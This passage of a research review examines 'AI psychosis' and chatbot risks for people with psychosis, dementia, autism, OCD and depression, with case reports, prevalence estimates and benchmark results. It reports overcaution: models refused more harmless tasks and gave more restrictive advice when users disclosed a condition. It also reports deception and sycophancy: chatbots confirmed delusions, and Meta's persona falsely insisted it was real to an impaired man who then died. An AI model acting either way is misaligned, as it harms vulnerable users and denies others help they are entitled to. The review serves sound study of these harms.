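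Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers connect this with the model's sycophancy. About 57% of the study period fell after the release, so an even spread would have put roughly 16 cases there. The excess is real, but by then far more people were using chatbots and doctors knew more about the problem, which could also explain the excess. The GPT-4o update notorious for sycophancy came almost a year after the model's release, so a count that starts in May 2024 is weak evidence about that update's effect.

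Psychiatric News lists two further limitations. All the patients came from one medical centre, and nobody has clinically validated the rating system the researchers used.

### A Danish search of case notes

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard ran a similar search in Denmark, covering 53,974 patients of one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, and found at least one of these terms in the notes of 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note separately and agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients.

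The Danish study covered any kind of psychiatric harm. Delusions were the most common (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Fewer than five patients had mania or a related state. The 11 patients with delusions were 0.02% of all patients in the study, close to Vanderbilt's figure. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

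Notes mentioning harm became more frequent over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater staff awareness, but calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". He argues that enough is known to urge caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. According to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), Torous expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came. Both could be right, since a typical clinic may see almost no cases even if the true number is several times what the records show.

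### Individual cases

Published case reports supply the detail that these searches lack. The best known, *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), describes a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis or mania. She came to believe that she could communicate with her brother, who had died three years earlier, through a chatbot. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, adds that she had worked on language models herself. The chatbot told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something".

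The patient was short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant when she became psychotic, and either can contribute to psychosis, so this is a less clear case of a chatbot making a healthy person ill than it first appears. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. Her psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped that medication, restarted the stimulant and gone back to long chatbot sessions. Because all three changed together, it is impossible to tell from the relapse which of them mattered.

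Other reports have the same difficulty. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They judged the chatbot to be one of several factors, not the main cause. The patient in Caldwell and Ho's *Machine madness* (2025) also had drug-induced psychosis.

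*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at an emergency department with delusions of grandeur, hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, a racing heart and fluctuating confusion, and hadn't slept for a week, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes as well.

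These reports show that a chatbot can contradict medical advice or reinforce a delusion during an acute illness, whatever caused the illness. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so we can't tell from them what share of affected people were previously healthy.

### OpenAI's estimates and why the rates don't match

OpenAI can look for signs of illness in people who never see a doctor. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

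A share this small still means a lot of people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and

$$800{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0007 = 560{,}000$$

The same rate applied to the 1.2 billion users in early December 2026 would give 840,000 people. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, so this figure is only an illustration.

OpenAI counted 560,000 users with signs of illness but didn't estimate how many ChatGPT had made worse, so the figure isn't a count of AI psychosis cases. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, so 800 million users who resembled the general population would include more than two and a half million people with it, whether or not chatbots did any harm.

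Its detection system also makes mistakes. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that only 0.01% of users really have such an emergency, and that the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. The share it flags is then

$$0.9 \times 0.01\% + 0.06\% \times 99.99\% \approx 0.07\%$$

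This matches the published figure, although the true rate in the example is seven times lower. The error rates are invented because OpenAI's post doesn't give the real ones. Missing many cases would lower the estimate instead.

| Source | Who was counted | Out of | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use | 215,712 mental health patients | 40 months | 0.013% |
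| Danish case notes | Patients with any psychiatric harm possibly linked to a chatbot | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 33 months | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania from any cause | More than 800 million users | One week | 0.07% |

The last two shares agree only by coincidence. Comparing a weekly rate with a total for several years also requires knowing how often the same people recur. OpenAI's yearly figure would still be 0.07% if the same users showed signs every week, but about 3.6% if they were different people each week.

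### How many cases the records miss

These figures don't measure the risk of using a chatbot, because the hospitals didn't know how many of their patients used one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that roughly 25% to 50% of respondents in surveys of the general public and of chatbot users turn to chatbots for mental health. It notes that estimates for psychiatric patients are largely absent.

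A records search also finds only what someone wrote down. Staff at neither hospital system routinely asked about chatbots, and people with psychosis are often guarded or don't think they are ill. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that some patients admit to using a chatbot but don't disclose what they told it, which may be the part a doctor most needs to know.

The estimated risk per user depends on how many patients used chatbots and how many cases the records captured. If half of Vanderbilt's patients used chatbots and the records captured every case, 28 cases would mean a risk of 0.026% per user over the period. If only a tenth used them and the records captured one case in ten, the risk would be 1.3%, or 50 times higher. The count of 28 could also be too high, since a researcher reading a note may blame a chatbot for a decline that would have happened anyway.

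### New cause, trigger, amplifier or new content

The sceptical view is that AI supplies new content for an old illness. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have built the technology of their time into their delusions for more than a century, and that more recent patients have believed websites or satellites were manipulating them. On this view, someone who now thinks a chatbot is sending them secret messages would otherwise have thought the television was sending them. The Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it show that this does happen. The sceptical view is less convincing where a chatbot has answered, agreed and added details of its own, which a television can't do.

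At the other extreme, a chatbot might cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise never have developed it. The three catalyst cases at Vanderbilt and the 26-year-old woman are the best candidates. But a person can carry a risk for years without symptoms, so the absence of earlier illness doesn't prove that they weren't vulnerable. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that Morrin and colleagues, who study these cases, concede that nobody can yet tell which people had risk factors beforehand.

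If they did, the chatbot may have triggered an episode that something else might have set off later. Medical records can't show whether the chatbot was a cause or a trigger, because they can't show what would have happened without it.

Most of the Vanderbilt cases fit the amplifier view, in which the illness comes first and the chatbot makes it worse. Amplification could still do serious harm, because a chatbot that reassures a psychotic person may delay treatment, and people who wait longer for treatment tend to do worse years later. But the evidence for amplification is also weaker than it looks, because researchers applied the label based on their interpretation of case notes. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

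The order of events is especially hard to work out in mania. A person who barely sleeps and is full of ideas may write to a chatbot all night, so heavy use just before an admission can be a symptom of the episode. The psychiatrist Karthik Sarma, who helped report the case of the 26-year-old woman, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem, according to López González.

### The case for several causes at once

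Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, argue that chatbot use alone won't explain why somebody falls ill, because genes, personality, stress and social support all contribute to mental illness and affect one another. They point to past alarms over radio, comic books and television, but accept that some such concerns prove valid. For example, the World Health Organization now recognises gaming disorder. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, similarly propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements.

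This is probably right, but it doesn't make the chatbot harmless. If an episode occurs only when inherited risk, lack of sleep and constant validation from a chatbot combine, removing any one of them would prevent it. Doctors can't change a patient's genes, but they can treat insomnia, and a company can change how its chatbot answers. The chatbot may therefore be the easiest cause to remove, even if its role is only partial.

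Chatbots might also help some patients. Morrin and colleagues suggest that a friendly, predictable chatbot could draw a person's attention away from threatening voices, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. This is still speculation, and Østergaard wants any such use tested in controlled trials as rigorous as those for other treatments.

### Studies that could settle the dispute

Shah and Morrin call for studies that follow large populations over time. The most useful would recruit young people at high risk of psychosis before they fall ill, and record their sleep, drug use, symptoms and chatbot use every week. If heavy chatbot use regularly came before the first symptoms, that would strengthen the case that it causes or triggers psychosis. If it rose only after symptoms began, it would look more like a symptom itself, although it could still make the illness worse.

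Chat logs could help establish the order of events because every message is timestamped. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford are studying patients' logs for this purpose, as López González describes. Matching the logs to medical records would show whether a delusion appeared first in the patient's messages or in the chatbot's. Researchers could also compare the weeks before a patient's episode with earlier weeks when the same patient was well. This would rule out genes and other fixed traits as explanations, but not changes such as a run of bad sleep.

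National statistics are less sensitive. If chatbots were causing many new illnesses, first episodes should become more common as use spreads, whereas under the new-content view only the subject of the delusions would change. But three catalyst cases among 215,712 patients in more than three years would be too few to distinguish from the normal variation in any hospital's admissions.

A randomised trial would give the clearest answer about whether chatbot use amplifies psychosis or mania. Researchers could randomly offer some patients who already use chatbots a less sycophantic version, or help with cutting down, while the others continue with usual care. If the first group had fewer or shorter relapses, that would be direct evidence that ordinary chatbot use had been making the illness worse.

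## Risks for people with dementia, intellectual disability, autism and other conditions

People with dementia or an intellectual disability may never see a psychiatrist, so psychiatric records would miss much of the harm a chatbot could do to them. The evidence on these groups, and on people with autism, anxiety or depression, comes mostly from interviews, social media posts and tests of models. Much of the rest is reasoning about which chatbot behaviours would worsen a known feature of a condition.

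### Dementia and brain injury

*DemMA* (2026), which describes software that simulates patients for training, notes that dementia shows up in conversation as repetition, contradictory recall and confusion about time. Someone who forgets a correction, or can't check a claim against what they know, is easier to deceive. A memory feature could also store a confused recollection as fact and repeat it later, though this risk is plausible but undocumented.

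The best-documented case involves a man who was cognitively impaired but had no dementia diagnosis. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, and the first available dementia screening was three months away. The Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes his Facebook Messenger exchanges with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta.

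His first message was the letter "T", apparently a typo, and the chatbot soon began flirting. He told it that he'd had a stroke and was confused. It said it had feelings for him and proposed meeting. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and gave him an address in New York and a door code. On 25 March he hurried out in the dark to catch a train, fell, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

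The whole transcript is about a thousand words, so the chatbot did not need a long relationship or a stored profile to deceive him. A notice said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the persona's name, next to a blue check mark like the one Meta uses for authentic profiles. His family tried hard to keep him at home, but they learned that his friend was a chatbot only when they looked at his phone the next day, too late to give him the correction most likely to have helped.

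His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. One case can't show whether she is right or how much his impairment contributed. Micky Small, who waited on a beach for a date that ChatGPT had promised, had no reported impairment. Meta's internal standards did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real or suggesting meetings, and Reuters found Meta's personas still doing both four months after the death. Meta declined to comment on the death.

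*Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* reports that some ethicists consider it especially wrong for a machine to pass as human with people who have dementia or delusions. Yet carers sometimes deceive people with dementia to spare them distress. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) notes that others commonly make these decisions for the person with dementia rather than with them.

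Chatbots that advise carers could make decisions about deceiving residents too easy. In *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, Kolb (2026) asked four models about fake bus stops, where care home residents who want to leave can wait for a bus that never comes. The question had five versions, ranging from a neutral enquiry to a ward manager's request for help installing a stop. Each model answered each version five times, and a judge model counted how many of seven points each answer covered, such as the deception involved or the need to assess each resident individually.

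| Model | Neutral question | Nurse asks for a recommendation | Ward manager asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.2 |

Most of the drop comes in the last version, which asks for practical help instead of an assessment, so the change of task may explain some of it, rather than sycophancy. The judge was also one of the four models being tested. The experiment concerns staff, not users with dementia.

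Evidence from people with dementia is sparse. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a trial in which eight people with early-stage dementia used a GPT-4 companion for about a month. They valued the novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful engagement, and stressed that the companion couldn't replace human contact. A systematic review, *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, concludes that such tools are most credible as an addition to therapist-led care. Therapists helped design the GPT-4 companion, so the trial is weak evidence about the effects of a flirtatious persona on a social network.

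### Intellectual disability

People with an intellectual disability have lifelong difficulties with reasoning, learning and everyday skills. A common concern is that they may acquiesce, answering yes whatever the question, and trust anyone who seems to have authority. A confident-sounding chatbot could lead such a user to agree with a false statement, then treat that agreement as the user's own view. This risk is still theoretical, and the argument may overstate how trusting people are. In *The Meaning of Ageing and the Educational Intervention*, a study unrelated to AI, older adults with mild intellectual disability distrusted people in authority because officials had failed to understand their needs.

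Better evidence is harder to gather because families and carers sometimes doubt that adults with an intellectual disability can decide for themselves whether to join a study, as *Barriers and Facilitators to Participation in Psychosocial Research* reports.

Coffey, Krahn and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities*, had five popular models write stories about people with and without intellectual disabilities. The models consistently portrayed those with disabilities as dependent, childlike and in need of supervision, according to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It’s Not Always Accurate* (2026). Because the models were writing stories rather than advising users, this doesn't show that a chatbot would talk down to a user who mentioned a disability.

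The same technology could make information much easier to use. *Improving the health of people with intellectual disability* suggests that models could turn appointment letters and care plans into Easy Read, a format with simple wording and pictures, if people with intellectual disabilities help design the tools and clinicians check the results.

### Autism

Many autistic people find it exhausting to "mask", or suppress their autistic traits to fit in. A chatbot doesn't get impatient or take offence at bluntness. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that people with autistic traits may be more likely to see chatbots as human-like and to use them in place of difficult real-world interactions.

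*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts about ChatGPT and autism, looking for first-person accounts by autistic users. People described using ChatGPT to get started on tasks, soften blunt emails and work out what others meant. One told it they were overwhelmed at a public pool and said the reply helped. Others regretted depending on it. One said they could no longer send an email without consulting ChatGPT and called this "the ultimate masking".

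Ma and colleagues sorted the remarks into 239 types of benefit and 50 types of risk. These are counts of kinds of remark, not of people, so they don't show that benefits are more common. Self-diagnosis appears as both a benefit and a risk. One user was glad that ChatGPT had helped confirm they were autistic "without a shadow of a doubt", while another warned that it agrees with whatever users suggest. The researchers label that risk "reinforcing delusional thinking", but the posts they quote are mostly about diagnosis, where a user may be mistaken without being deluded.

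Evidence on emotional attachment is mixed. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), eight of 13 people in relationships with AI companions volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD, and called this a key reason the relationship was fulfilling. But the study sought out people with AI companions, so it can't show whether autistic people are more likely to form such relationships. In the posts examined by *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025), users with autism or ADHD wrote more about practical usefulness than emotional connection.

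### Obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have distressing, unwanted thoughts and perform repetitive acts to relieve them, such as asking for reassurance (for example, that their hands are clean). In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, all the OCD patients said that reassurance usually made them feel better, compared with only half of those with health anxiety. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* explains that the relief is temporary and that reassurance helps to keep the disorder going by stopping people from discovering that what they fear wouldn't have happened.

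The best-supported psychological treatment for obsessive–compulsive disorder, exposure and response prevention, has patients face what they fear without performing their usual ritual. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that the treatment depends on "therapeutic friction", the discomfort, delay and uncertainty a patient must tolerate to learn. Relatives asked for reassurance supply some friction because they hesitate, get tired, or agree with a therapist to stop answering. A chatbot answers immediately, as often as the patient asks, and can rephrase its answer until it fits the exact doubt. It may also go along with the fear, for instance by listing improbable ways of catching HIV from a door handle.

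A system's memory of past conversations could help or harm here. It might let the system tailor reassurance more closely to a person's fears, or recognise when they ask the same question repeatedly.

The theory rests on well-studied human behaviour, but Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with this learning. They propose experiments that vary how certain or quick an answer is while keeping its source the same. They also say their case will be weaker if how much patients use AI predicts their outcomes better than why they use it. The closest evidence so far is the analysis in *LLM Use for Mental Health*, where anxious users' posts suggested that constant access can feed compulsive reassurance-seeking.

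Dohnány and colleagues argue that people with social anxiety may prefer chatbots to other people because a chatbot brings no risk of rejection, and may therefore lose chances to test their fears with others. *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (2025), which surveyed 159 people and interviewed 17, found that trust depends partly on the severity of symptoms, and that people with milder symptoms focused on accuracy and control. The study covered attitudes, so it doesn't show whether chatbot users avoid people more.

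### Depression and loneliness

An agreeable chatbot might endorse a depressed person's belief that nothing will ever improve. Two results mentioned earlier make this plausible: OpenAI said that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o reinforced negative emotions, and the extra errors made by Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models were especially frequent when users expressed sadness. Neither result shows that agreement makes depression worse.

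Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, describe a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 people. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, but participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* finds mixed effects, which depend on the user's vulnerability and on whether they want practical or emotional help. Chatbots built for therapy look more promising. Hopkins and colleagues cite two meta-analyses suggesting that these may reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety.

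A model can also point people towards help. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 840 messages based on depression and anxiety questionnaires, covering 42 symptoms at four levels of severity. The models referred users to professionals or helplines far more often for mild symptoms than for none. They differed greatly in how they responded to symptoms worse than mild, although mental health first-aid guidelines suggest that referrals should keep rising with severity. Telling a model to play a fictional character substantially reduced referrals. The characters came from Character.AI, where each had taken part in over 100 million chats, so this weakness affects a common kind of use.

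### When a user discloses a diagnosis

A user might mention a diagnosis hoping for more suitable advice. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how disclosing autism affected the advice of six models, using 345,000 answers to questions such as whether to join colleagues for drinks. Each scenario offered two reasonable choices, one linked to a stereotype about autistic people.

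Models were about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining a social invitation when the user disclosed autism. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining 74.4% of the time with the disclosure and 15.5% without it. Most models also became more likely to advise against dates, confrontations and new experiences. Disclosure had little effect in scenarios about honesty, meanness or low intelligence.

Stereotypes explain only part of how disclosing autism changes a model's advice. The study also had users claim a stereotypical trait directly, for example by saying they were introverted. If a model were only assuming that autistic users had those traits, the two kinds of disclosure should have shifted its advice in similar ways across scenarios. But the average correlation between the two shifts was only 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the model. General caution towards anyone with a diagnosis might explain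 some of the rest.

Whether the cautious advice is worse depends on the person. Some of the 11 autistic adults Wohn and colleagues interviewed found it affirming, while others found it infantilising. One said it "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics." Staying at home after an exhausting day may be sensible, but a chatbot that remembers a single disclosure could repeat that advice every week, which would leave the user with fewer people to talk to. The study didn't test this, and the models it used are now old.

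Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave models multi-step tasks with or without a short profile of the user's job and hobbies. A third version of the prompt added "I have a mental health condition" to the profile. The table shows how often three Claude models refused harmless tasks.

| Model | No profile | Ordinary profile | Profile with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
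| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

For Opus and Haiku, more than half of the total increase came from the ordinary profile. Across all models, the added effect of disclosure was modest and not always statistically reliable. The tasks were harmless versions of harmful ones, so models were probably more likely to refuse them than everyday requests. In a smaller check on three models, disclosing a physical disability or chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect. Yildirim warns against assuming stigma is the cause, since companies may apply stricter safety rules to users who seem vulnerable.

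Overcautious AI responses can put people off seeking help. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), many users found generic advice to seek professional help dismissive or out of reach, and wellness tips could upset participants with disabilities. Mental health professionals in the same study generally supported referral because they considered model output too unpredictable for a crisis.

### The dispute over the label "vulnerable"

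Some disability advocates and researchers object to treating whole groups as vulnerable, because protection can become a reason to restrict or monitor them. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, warn that assistive robots can reduce disabled people's autonomy in this way. Restricting access to generative AI can also harm disabled people who rely on it. Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, held focus groups with 20 disabled people, two of whom had an intellectual or developmental disability. Many were sceptical of generative AI but kept using it because they needed it.

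Some objections to surveillance are practical. To give vulnerable users special treatment, a company must first identify them, perhaps by inferring a diagnosis from private conversations. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, models used similar clues to single out users they could exploit. *Beyond the Single Turn* also cites reports of families who called for mental health help and were met by police, a particular danger for communities that already face heavy surveillance. At home, carers often control internet access for adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, but in *An Exploratory Study of Internet Use and Safety Concerns for Adults* they reported having little training for it.

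One reply is that some people face greater risks, and that ignoring this leaves them unprotected. The law may also need the category, for example to ban AI that exploits a person's disability. Others answer that people can be protected without being excluded. Pennsylvania ODP's *AI Companions*, official guidance for people with intellectual disabilities and their carers, warns of privacy, emotional and safety problems but also commits the agency to widening access to technology. The Tech Policy Press commentary *As AI Companions Reshape Teen Life, Neurodivergent Youth Deserve a Voice* argues that neurodivergent teenagers should help set the safety standards.

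The Meta case supports regulating how chatbots behave rather than basing rules on users' diagnoses. Wongbandue had no diagnosis, so he would not have qualified for a safeguard reserved for people with dementia. A ban on chatbots claiming to be human would have covered him without requiring anyone to disclose a condition. Such general rules work less well for OCD, because an answer that reassures most people may feed the compulsion of someone with the condition. A chatbot can adjust for this only if it has information about the user's condition, and the least intrusive way to get that information is for the user to volunteer it.

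## Safeguards in products and in general law

Companies can change how a chatbot behaves much faster than legislatures can. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update four days after the release began, and no law required it to. But a company can drop a voluntary safeguard just as quickly, and few publish evidence that theirs work. New laws mostly protect children. They are strongest on suicide, sexual content and chatbots that pose as people, and offer the least protection when a chatbot slowly makes an adult more confident in a mistake.

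### Training models to push back

A developer who wants less sycophancy can reward a model for correcting users, train it on replies that experts approve of, and hold back versions that fail a test. OpenAI's post on sensitive conversations, which also gives its estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, describes a similar approach in an update to GPT-5. More than 170 clinicians helped with the update, including by defining good and bad replies to people with signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. In an automated test using difficult mental health conversations, 92% of the updated model's replies met the definition of a good reply, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the update with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable replies.

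The 92% mainly shows that the model learned what OpenAI set out to teach it, since the company chose the definition, trained the model to meet it and ran the test. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts differ on what makes a good reply.

A model can also do well on such a test and still flatter people once it has stored information about them. GPT-5.2 became far more likely to adopt a user's moral errors when it used the memory system Mem0, so companies need to test a model together with its memory feature.

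### Limiting memory, or letting users edit it

A product can store less information about its users, store it in a different form, or leave it out of answers where it could do harm. In tests by Bensal and colleagues, storing summaries of whole conversations cut Mem0's moral errors by about two thirds.

Leaving out memory entries requires a judgement about each one. In the headache example, the entry about warfarin made the answer safer, while the entry about dismissive doctors made it more flattering. A product could answer medical questions using stored medical facts and ignore stored opinions. However, a distrust of doctors may explain why someone has gone without treatment, and a good answer might need to address that. Switching memory off altogether avoids these judgements, but the answer would no longer account for the warfarin.

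ChatGPT also lets users view and correct what it has stored, or open a temporary chat that doesn't draw on it. These controls work for mistakes that the user recognises, such as a single headache recorded as a chronic condition, but they work badly for false beliefs that the user holds. Someone wrongly convinced that they have founded a new branch of mathematics would leave an entry about it in place. A relative would be more likely to spot the problem, but giving relatives access would expose everything else the user had told the chatbot.

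### Break reminders and warnings

ChatGPT interrupts long sessions to suggest a break. A pause gives people a chance to sleep or talk to someone else, and the reminder doesn't depend on detecting what they are discussing. OpenAI lists the reminders among its protections but gives no figures on how many people stop when they see one.

A reminder after one or three hours reaches only unusually heavy users, since OpenAI puts teenagers' average use of ChatGPT at under 15 minutes a day (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Heavy users may well be the right people to reach, but serious harm doesn't always take hours. Thongbue Wongbandue's entire exchange with Meta's flirtatious persona was about a thousand words long. In the mathematical model of delusional spirals, a trusting user whose chatbot keeps following a stored false belief becomes 99% confident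 in it after about 43 rounds, or less than an hour and a half at two minutes a round.

Many reminders also tell users that they are talking to a machine. This helps someone who thinks the chatbot is a person, but is much less useful to someone who thinks an AI has become conscious, because that person already accepts that it is an AI.

Warnings about chatbot flattery greatly reduced spirals in simulations, but they would probably help real people less. A warning and labels did little to protect readers from a chatbot promoting sponsored books.

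### Detecting distress over a whole conversation

A filter that checks one message at a time will catch an explicit statement about suicide, but it can miss someone who becomes more suspicious or sleepless over several days. A system that follows the whole conversation can add up weak signs. If each message $x_i$ is somewhat more likely to come from a person in trouble than from anyone else, the odds that this user is in trouble after $n$ messages are

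$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{in trouble})}{P(x_i \mid \text{not in trouble})}$$

Suppose that one user in 10,000 is in serious trouble, and that such a user is 1.2 times as likely as other users to send each message observed. A single message is then very weak evidence. After 25 messages the odds that the user is in trouble have grown about 95-fold, but the probability is only about 1%. After 50 messages it is nearly 50%.

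Real messages are less informative than this, because they repeat one another. A novelist drafting scenes with a paranoid narrator could also produce the same 50 messages. The system must therefore either act late or act on many false alarms. Which is better depends on the action it takes, since offering a helpline number by mistake does little harm but calling the police by mistake can be dangerous.

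### Tests of whether models reinforce delusions

Two public tests use simulated users to check how models respond to delusional ideas. Samuel Paech, an independent researcher who also worked on the chat-log study by Moore's team, released Spiral-Bench in August 2025. In each of 30 conversations, another language model plays a suggestible user for 20 turns, and the tested model isn't told that this is a role-play. A judge model marks each instance of protective behaviour, such as pushing back, calming the user down or suggesting outside help. It also marks risky behaviour, such as praise, escalation, claims of consciousness, harmful advice and support for a delusion. It rates the strength of each instance, and a weighted total gives a safety score from 0 to 100. In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86, while DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 22.4.

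*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, a benchmark of 16 scripted 12-turn scenarios. In each one, a user's romantic, grandiose or self-referential delusion grows until the user asks for help with something harmful. The team tested eight models on these scenarios and scored the replies in three ways.

| Score | Scale | Average for the eight models |
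|---|---|---|
| Delusion confirmation | 0 (brings the user back to reality) to 2 (amplifies the delusion) | 0.91 |
| Harm enablement | 0 (refuses) to 2 (helps fully) | 0.69 |
| Safety intervention | 0 (none) or 1 (suggests help) | 0.37 |

In 51 of the 128 runs, the model never suggested help. Models did worse when the user only hinted at a harmful plan than when the user stated it openly. Models that confirmed delusions more also tended to enable more harm, with a correlation of 0.77.

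All these models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. Their wide spread still shows that language models don't inevitably reinforce delusions. But both tests reward resistance, so a model that contradicted everybody would do well on them. They are also short compared with the conversations that have caused the most concern.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

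OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. Its example was a model that correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that violates the safeguards. Moore and colleagues suspect a similar decline, because claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. They also cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which ten rounds of discussion substantially changed models' answers to a moral dilemma.

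One likely reason is that the model's context fills up. The developer's instructions make up most of the context at the start, but after a thousand messages they are a tiny part, and the rest is mostly the user's ideas and the model's own earlier agreement. Mehta and colleagues found that once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it. Training and testing on mostly short exchanges would make this worse, since the model would get little practice at changing course late in a conversation.

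Failures would accumulate even if the safeguard never weakened. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in a thousand times, the chance of at least one in $n$ replies is

$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

If a chatbot fails in 0.1% of its replies and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 2% over 20 replies, about the length of a Spiral-Bench conversation. The longest conversation in the logs had 5,067 messages. If about half came from the chatbot, the chance of at least one failure there is 92%. A company could therefore report a very low failure rate per reply and still fail most of its heaviest users at some point.

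### The cost of overcorrection

A chatbot that looks for delusions everywhere will mistreat people who have none. Fiction is the clearest case, since a writer may want a character's paranoia to grow from scene to scene, and a model that keeps interrupting to ask whether the writer is safe can't help write that story. But Moore's team also describes users whose role-play became part of a real delusional spiral, so a blanket exemption for fiction would miss them.

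Psychiatrists don't normally call a belief delusional if others in the person's culture or faith share it. A user who writes that God answered a prayer may be describing ordinary worship, while one who believes that God has chosen them to found a new religion through ChatGPT may need help. The two can use similar words, and a chatbot with no information about the user's background has little basis for telling them apart. Personal information could improve its answer.

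Safeguards can have drawbacks for people in distress too. Many find automatic referrals to a professional dismissive, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused more harmless tasks when the user's profile mentioned a mental health condition. Some users also value the warmth that safer training may remove. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, people who had grown attached to the old model protested, and the company restored it for paying users within days. Their protest shows that a company can lose customers by making a chatbot less agreeable, though not that GPT-4o was good for them.

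To measure this drawback, developers would need to pair each delusional test conversation with a harmless one that looks like it. A good model would push back in the first and carry on normally in the second.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

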